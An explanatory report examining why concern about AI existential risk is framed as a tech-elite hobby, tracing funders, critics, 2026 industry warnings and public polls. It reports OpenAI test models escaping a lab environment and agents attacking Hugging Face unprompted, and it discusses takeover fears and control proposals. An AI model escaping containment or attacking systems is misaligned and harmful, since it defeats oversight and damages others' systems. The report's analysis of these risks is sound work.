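# AI Risk as a Concern of Tech Elites: Where the Framing Comes From, Why It Is Mocked, and What the Public Thinks

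## What does it mean to call AI risk a hobby of tech elites?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence worry that systems far more capable than humans could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently powerless. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* summarizes two ideas behind the worry, neither of which requires the system to be malicious. Misalignment means that the system's goals differ from ours. Instrumental convergence means that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, both of which can include people.

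Philosophers call a danger on this scale an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's future. The term also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent machine-run tyranny. The worry is mostly about AI systems that don't exist yet. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the chatbot Claude), calls the risk from existing models low, but he fears the models that may follow once AI can improve itself.

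Critics often call concern about AI risk a hobby of tech elites, a billionaire's fantasy, a sales pitch, or a religion for programmers. They are describing the people who worry, but they usually want the listener to draw a conclusion about the worry too. Whether the listener should do so is a separate question, and it helps to know first who these people are.

### Who voices the worry, and the words they use

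In September 2026 the most prominent warnings about AI risk came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A few hours later Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Their colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes all three, along with the call for a global slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published days later.

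Many people who say such things do not work for an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in developing AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have funded work on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaign against building such systems at all, including in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

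Politicians have also called for limits on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel in Britain, have each proposed to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes their bills alongside a protest in Warsaw, where activists had about thirty robots chant for regulation. The activists' demands were about jobs and accountability, and people can want strict AI laws for such reasons without fearing extinction. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari asks for a pause on advanced AI development in response to Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, who had just warned that people may lose control of the technology.

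AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, which in this report mainly means very capable ones. A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, and the term is mostly an insult. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The estimates people give aren't directly comparable because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Hinton's, as New Humanist gives it, is 10% within thirty years if governments do not regulate AI strongly. Amodei's 10 to 25% is for things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of extinction.

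Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it is a large funder of AI safety. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong and related blogs, where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, oppose efforts to slow it, and often call their opponents "doomers".

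These movements have overlapping memberships, and some critics group several of them under the acronym TESCREAL. But a person can fear AI without accepting the philosophy behind them. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* rejects longtermism outright but still supports preventing catastrophe for the sake of people alive today. Rival camps in Silicon Valley also share assumptions. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists several, including that the future will get very strange very quickly and that AI will do much to determine its course. Someone who doubts both of these may see doomers and accelerationists as part of the same movement.

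### Four claims in one phrase

People who call AI risk a hobby of tech elites tend to run together four claims:

- The elite claim: only rich technologists hold the worry.
- The motive claim: they voice it for money, influence or status.
- The distraction claim: it draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing.
- The dismissal: the worry is therefore false, or not worth hearing.

Many writers hold some of these claims without the others. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* makes the motive claim, that the industry keeps telling people its product could kill them because this "excites investors", but its writer also wants somebody to stop the danger. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is a left-wing attack on the companies, and its title treats the warning as a reason to shut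 the product down. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) denies that AI will exterminate the human race, but he thinks the idea may help the movement against big tech, which is close to the opposite of the distraction claim.

The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from other harms has supporters of several kinds. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) complains that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes privacy hazards, misinformation and biased algorithms seem trivial. In The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows*, a conservative columnist wants policymakers to forget the science fiction and look at civil rights, which AI threatens through its use in policing and security.

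### A worked example

*The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026), published in the magazine Liberal Currents on 23 October, touches on all four claims within a few paragraphs. It responds to the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. Arc Digital ran the opening and sent its readers to Liberal Currents for the rest.

Grossman makes a fairly careful version of the elite claim, writing that a small group of people dominates the tech industry's conception of AI safety, and that they believe with near-religious certainty that a superintelligence will soon arrive and take over the world. This is narrower than saying that only rich technologists worry. A small group could dominate the industry's thinking while millions of other people worried too, and the group need not be rich. The point about certainty fits Yudkowsky, whose book title leaves little room for doubt. It fits Hubinger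 less well, who puts the chance of extinction somewhat above 10% and may well expect humanity to survive.

In the article, Grossman mistakenly attributes the figure of more than 10% to the researcher who resigned. It came from Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. The error matters a little when weighing motives, because someone who leaves a company has different things to gain and lose by speaking than someone who stays.

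Grossman argues that society already has proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that for people who oppose using those methods, "apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction". He says only that the fantasies can be useful, and he names nobody in that sentence. The motive he has in mind is the wish to avoid ordinary regulation, not the wish to impress investors. His claim is about who benefits, and he would need evidence about Coxon or Hubinger to explain why either of them spoke.

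Grossman mainly argues that fixating on apocalypse distracts from the problems of AI that already exists. He cites American forces in Iran who relied too heavily on AI targeting and bombed an elementary school, killing over 100 children; a health insurer, UnitedHealth, that allegedly used an error-prone model to deny claims; and chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves. He adds that these problems often arise because people overrate what the technology can do. If he is right, that is a reason for caution about present systems, but it would weaken the case for worrying about extinction only with a further argument that future systems will stay just as limited.

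Grossman's considered position seems to be that existential risk gets too much attention, which is a more modest and defensible claim than a full dismissal. He concedes that the risk "deserves some attention", although the subtitle's claim that none of AI's problems "involves a digital demon that kills us all" and the word "fantasies" both suggest that he dismisses it entirely.

### Why the dismissal does not follow

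Whether advanced AI could destroy humanity depends on what such systems will be able to do, what goals they will have and whether people can control them. The elite, motive and distraction claims are not evidence about any of these, and would not be even if everyone who feared AI were a billionaire trying to push up a share price and newspapers had stopped covering anything else. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief by its origins the genetic fallacy.

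Rejecting a claim because the speaker has a financial interest in it would also rule out warnings against regulating AI. Peter Thiel, who has invested in a range of AI companies, warned early on that fear would lead governments to overregulate AI. New Humanist observes that this warning was easy to dismiss as what an investor would say. If a financial interest were enough to make a claim false, Amodei's interest would show that AI is safe and Thiel's would show that it is dangerous, so the test contradicts itself.

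*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is a particularly clear example of the mistake. It lists catastrophes that never arrived, such as the population bomb and peak oil, then says the question is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why people make such charges. The record of failed prophecies is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but it isn't enough to show that these charges are wrong, because the earlier prophecies were about different things and failed for different reasons. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) expresses the same weariness with technological doom, but still grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the general pattern.

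The distraction claim also fails to support dismissing AI risk because it partly assumes that the risk is small. Attention to extinction is a distraction if extinction is very unlikely. But if the chance is 10%, a society that spent all its time on biased algorithms would be distracted from a serious danger. A critic can show that coverage of one topic crowds out coverage of another, but needs some view of the size of the danger to call that a mistake.

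The remaining, softer version of the dismissal is that the worry may be true but is not worth hearing. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna roughly take this view. According to Religion News Service, they recommend that people ignore both the utopian and the apocalyptic visions and look at who holds power now. That could be good advice if controlling the companies today would also deal with whatever they build later. But somebody would have to argue for this, and they would have to take the larger danger seriously enough to explain how present-day controls would contain it.

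### Why motives still matter

Most readers cannot ignore who is speaking and look only at the arguments, because very few people can inspect a frontier model (one of the most capable systems that companies have built) or judge a technical paper about it. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) responds to people who think that non-experts have no right to comment by arguing that, in a democracy, everyone may take part in deciding what to do about dangerous technologies. This is a good answer, but having a right to an opinion does not help anyone check a technical claim. For that, most people rely on testimony, so they need to consider who is giving it.

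In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. A researcher with nothing to gain would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing that alarm should raise the reader's estimate to about 17%, because (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.174. If a company profits from alarm and would raise it 80% of the time either way, its alarm should leave the reader's estimate at 5%.

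So a strong enough motive can make a warning useless as evidence, but it cannot normally turn the warning into evidence of safety. The estimate would fall below 5% only if the company were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was.

The elite claim also affects how much weight agreement among researchers deserves, though its supporters rarely spell this out. Ten researchers who reached the same conclusion separately are much stronger evidence than one, but ten who learned it from the same few blogs, and who took jobs at AI companies partly because they already believed it, may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Marks's remark about senior employees is ambiguous in a similar way. They may worry more because they know more, or people who worry and think the technology enormously powerful may be more likely to reach senior positions.

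In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes a related complaint that journalists reported what Coxon and Hubinger said with dismayingly little interest in where their claims came from, assuming that people who make a technology must know best. He has a point, because being good at building a model does not obviously make someone good at forecasting what its successors will do to civilisation. But this is a reason to give insiders less weight, and a reader who gives them none is left with whatever estimate they started with.

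### What evidence would bear on each claim

Taken literally, the claim that only tech elites worry about AI risk is false, since neither Sanders nor Ansari is a technologist. The more interesting questions are how many ordinary people share the worry, how many researchers outside the companies do, and how much of the advocacy would continue without money from tech fortunes. Polls, surveys of scientists and funding records can help answer them.

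The best evidence about motive would be what people say in private and what they do when honesty would hurt their interests. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, recalls that Meta set up self-governance schemes from around 2018, and that jury trials almost a decade later revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Internal documents of that kind from an AI company would be far better evidence than guesses about character. Without them, one can look at whether warnings rise and fall with fundraising, and whether the companies lobby against the rules that their warnings seem to justify. Incentives alone cannot establish motive. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic hopes to raise more than $100 billion from a share offering, and that its draft prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to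 humanity". A cynic can read the warning as a boast about the product, but a company also has legal reasons to list its risks for investors.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms is about cause and effect, so testing it requires a comparison. One test is whether coverage of present harms, or money and legislation to deal with them, fell when talk of extinction rose. Another is whether people who have just read about extinction care less about biased algorithms than people who have not. Quoting many articles about the apocalypse doesn't establish either effect.

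Only evidence about AI can support the claim that the worry is false, and the biographies of the people who worry are not such evidence. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* calls AI doomerism "fan fiction" and begins with the teenage Yudkowsky, a self-described genius who wanted to build superintelligence before he came to fear it. A reader may reasonably trust Yudkowsky less after that, but his history doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind existential AI risk. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the argument that depends on it is weaker, whoever makes it. Tests and accidents are also relevant evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an exercise and joined other AI agents in attacking the technology firm Hugging Face. The episode is evidence that companies can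 lose control of present systems for a few days, which is still far from extinction.

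## How did the concern come to be identified with wealthy technologists?

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all warned that machines might slip out of human control, and none of them got rich from technology. Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

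These men had other jobs and needed no funding to issue their warnings. Rich technologists became involved around 2000, when a few people wanted to work on the problem full time and needed someone to fund them.

### The first donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about superintelligence, and from 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff worked on managing risks that most AI scientists ignored.

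In 2006 the institute began organising the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Peter Thiel helped pay for it, and Stanford University was an early partner. The San Francisco Chronicle called the opening event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. So the link with tech money and unusual philosophy is old, and journalists noticed it early. The sums seem to have been modest, since in 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

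Jaan Tallinn, who had made his money from Skype, became interested in AI risk after reading Yudkowsky. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and told him that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. The next year he, Price and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its researchers also work on engineered diseases, nuclear security and biodiversity loss. Price and Rees were established academics with no technology to sell, but accounts that describe the movement as a rich man's hobby tend to mention Tallinn but not them.

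Elon Musk was the concern's first really famous spokesman. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found, which passed much of the money on to university research teams. Leading AI researchers signed an open letter the same month calling for work on making AI safe and beneficial, after a conference in Puerto Rico that the Cambridge centre had helped to organise. Musk's remark about the demon is probably much better remembered than the names of any of those researchers.

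Yudkowsky, who had no fortune or university post, and Bostrom, an academic, both made the argument before Tallinn and Musk paid for more work on it, so the donors did not invent the worry. They did help decide who could make a career of it, and a researcher whose salary depends on one or two donors who already believe in a danger isn't a fully independent judge of it.

### Donors who became investors

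In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Musk and Thiel. It received much less in donations, which OpenAI put in 2024 at under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, and to make sure it went well. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under non-profit control, quotes founding documents that require it to work for "all of humanity" and not for anyone's private gain. The letter also quotes Altman saying in 2017 that the founders never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

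Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest funders of AI safety through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. According to its published grants, it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017. It recommended about $2.1 million over two years for MIRI in 2019 and a further $7.7 million over two years in 2020. OpenAI, which was building the technology, therefore received about three times as much as MIRI, the better-known organisation warning against it, received from those two grants. MIRI had other donors, including Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum and gave several million dollars' worth of it in 2021.

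In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz took part. Some of the people who had funded warnings about AI now owned part of a company that built it. Thiel and Musk had similarly invested years earlier in DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google later bought. Critics who suspect a conflict of interest can point to these investments, although whether the warnings serve the companies is a separate question.

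Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did the most damage to the reputation of this group of donors. In February 2022 he launched the Future Fund, which by the end of June had committed about $132 million to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX and its sister company also invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

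The administrators of the bankrupt company then sought records of $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. They also tried to recover about $5 million that they said had helped a non-profit buy a historic hotel, which rationalists and effective altruists used for conferences. Bankman-Fried's crime had nothing to do with AI, but a few months before AI risk reached the front pages, newspapers had spent weeks explaining effective altruism as the philosophy of a disgraced billionaire.

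### The 2023 letters and the names in the headlines

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The first signatories listed were two academics, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the field's standard textbook. The New York Times headline was "Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.", and Reuters also named Musk and called the rest "others". Reuters reported that the institute's main funders included the Musk Foundation.

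More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. Editors had ordinary reasons to put Musk in the headlines, since most readers had heard of him and few had heard of Bengio. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, and within months of signing he launched his own AI company. Readers who knew only the headlines could easily have taken the letter for a move by one rich man against his competitors.

The heads of the leading companies had not signed the pause letter, but they spoke up in May. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a call for oversight of superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that they asked regulators not to apply similar standards to technology "far below this bar". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that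 reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories began with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The New York Times headline called the signatories "Industry Leaders," although its article also counted researchers and engineers among the more than 350 people who had signed. The BBC referred to "experts" and singled out the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its opening sentence. The emphasis was defensible as news, because company chiefs seldom say that their product might contribute to human extinction. But it also meant that readers would remember a statement headed by two academics as the industry's. These are a handful of prominent examples, and a fair measure of the coverage would need a count across many outlets.

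That October, Politico published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", in which Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Bordelon also described Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic, and quoted critics who feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote dangers and rules that suited the biggest companies.

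The story was legitimate because lawmakers with few technical staff depend on the advisers they have, and the public has an interest in knowing who pays those advisers. But "took over" is a strong phrase for a dozen or so fellows in a city full of corporate lobbyists. Bordelon's reporting established that Moskovitz's money had bought access for people who knew about AI. Showing that it had changed policy would require finding decisions that offices with a fellow made and similar offices without one did not.

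### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, gave critics a theory to go with the funding history. They began using the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, and in April 2024 the journal First Monday published their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". The letters stand for these movements, in roughly the order in which they appeared:

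- Transhumanism, which promotes the technological enhancement of human beings.
- Extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving machines will bring a sudden break in history.
- Cosmism, in its modern form a hope that minds will merge with technology and spread through space.
- Rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong.
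- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as a program that transcribes speech, because there is a standard for success and failure. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test artificial general intelligence for safety in this way, because nobody has specified what it is supposed to do. They start from this problem and ask why so many well-funded laboratories treat building it as an obvious goal.

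Gebru and Torres argue that the founders and funders of these laboratories absorbed a set of overlapping ideologies that promise a utopia of enhanced or digital minds. They trace that promise back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement through people such as the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They claim that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build general AI. They also claim that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. In their view, doomers and accelerationists are two factions of one movement, since both believe that general AI will bring either paradise or extinction.

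The social part of the argument has a good deal of support. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both called themselves transhumanists, and the same few donors recur across the movement's charities and companies. The Guardian reported that a self-described "liberal eugenicist" attended a conference at the hotel in the FTX case. That is uncomfortable for the organisers, but one guest list does not show what most people in the movement believe.

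Critics have mostly attacked the grouping. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, objects that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who are on the left and sympathetic to transhumanism, call the idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together contradictory doctrines. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the idea is highly polemical and points out that it ignores the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit. Torres has replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

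The objection that the doctrines contradict each other is weaker than it looks, because people in one social circle can quarrel and still share funders, friends and assumptions. The claim that the doctrines descend from eugenics is harder to defend. Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism, but effective altruism also grew out of Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should do far more for those dying of hunger elsewhere. Many effective altruists spend their time and money on malaria and have no interest in redesigning the human species. The lineage also does not include Turing or Wiener, or explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed late in their careers.

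People who use the acronym to dismiss AI risk also tend to miss the paper's main subject. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies are building general AI, and they conclude that researchers should stop trying to build it and work on well-defined systems instead. Yudkowsky and MIRI, whom they include in the bundle, also want nobody to build it, but for very different reasons. Torres does not consider the companies' products harmless either. The summary at the start of Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the people's consent.

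### The warnings of 2026

For most of this history, the rich people associated with AI risk were donors, and several of the best-known people speaking about it came from outside the AI companies. In 2026, during a series of events that began with an accident, the companies' employees and chief executives began doing much of the speaking.

Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In the week of 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that two OpenAI test models had escaped a laboratory environment and reached the open internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200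 agents had joined the attack. The figures are compatible because one model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about how AI systems could take over AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such a shift. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* named Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories, and two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters. By the next day the statement had 1,224 signatures.

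The headline on Gold's report described the employees as "calling for a slowdown", but they had asked only for the means to slow down later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also admired how the drafters had avoided spelling out the existential threats, which let people sign without endorsing any particular view of them. The signatures therefore don't show that 1,224 insiders expect extinction, or even think it fairly likely.

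Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he posted. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He thought avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also said that the fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed it more strongly in private.

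Coxon does not closely match the image of a wealthy technologist with something to sell. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees had to stay for six months to receive any. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, and that his complaint was about what the pressure to win would do later.

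Evan Hubinger wrote in his supporting post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with human goals and was not clearly on track to find one. This admission got less attention than his estimate of the chance of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took the post for a blunder or for advertising, and noted that influential figures in AI had been giving similar estimates for years. The debate had begun before Anthropic existed, although millions of readers encountered it that week as a revelation from inside the company.

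Amodei responded to the changed situation on 12 September, four days after the resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. This was a large shift from January, when *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. His reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery.

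Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He also argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Signers of the 2023 letter could answer that it is easier to agree on how to slow development before a slowdown is needed, and that in the meantime Amodei had built one of the companies that now needed slowing.

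On 30 November the heads of both companies published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them as compulsory risk assessments, independent tests that could block a model, embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement, and authority for regulators to stop models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considered a full stop or pause neither feasible nor desirable, which separates him from MIRI and, to a lesser degree, from Coxon.

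In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

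## Who worries that AI could destroy humanity?

Many people with no connection to the AI industry worry that AI could destroy humanity, although the best-known warnings of 2026 came from people who build it. YouGov (2026) polled American citizens between 31 March and 2 April, five months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and found that 45% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Only 15% of the sample had ever worked in the technology industry, so even if all of those workers were concerned, at least 30% of the sample were concerned and had never worked in tech.

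So the claim that only tech elites worry about this is wrong, since tens of millions of other people say they do too. But telling a pollster that you are concerned takes no effort, and figures from other polls in the same year ranged from 27% to 73%. Any one figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the pollsters measured.

### What the 2026 polls found

Besides YouGov, three pollsters asked Americans fairly directly about the end of humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll for The Argument, a political magazine. The research firm Public First ran one for Politico in the week after Coxon's resignation, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the detailed answers. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans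 Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the Quinnipiac poll's dates and sample size.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
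| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Politico added its three groups together and wrote that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

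Several other polls that autumn covered related subjects, and people sometimes cite them as if they were about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a single car crash to mass killing. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac also reported 73%, but for a different question, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure could include people who fear only fraud and unemployment.

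In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published a poll in which 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One interviewee, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up. Many people probably worry about both their jobs and losing control of AI, and don't separate the two as clearly as a questionnaire does.

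### Has the worry grown?

Polls by different firms are poor evidence of a trend because each firm words its question differently. But YouGov has used nearly the same wording since April 2023. That month, 19% of the 20,810 adults it polled were very concerned about AI ending the human race, and 27% were somewhat concerned. The question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and either could have made people more concerned.

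So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens that month and removed the nudges. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and let people say AI could not possibly be that cause, which 10% did. The results were almost identical, at 18% and 28%. In spring 2026 they were 18% and 27%.

The total therefore went from 46% to 45% in three years, during which AI systems improved enormously. It may have dipped and recovered in between, but it showed no sign of a steady rise up to April 2026. General unease about AI has been similarly flat. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. Pew's figure had jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, around the time most people first heard of ChatGPT. Gallup (2026) did find that, after two years of becoming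 more positive about AI, Americans became more negative in 2026, especially young adults, but it asked about matters such as AI's overall impact and its effect on jobs.

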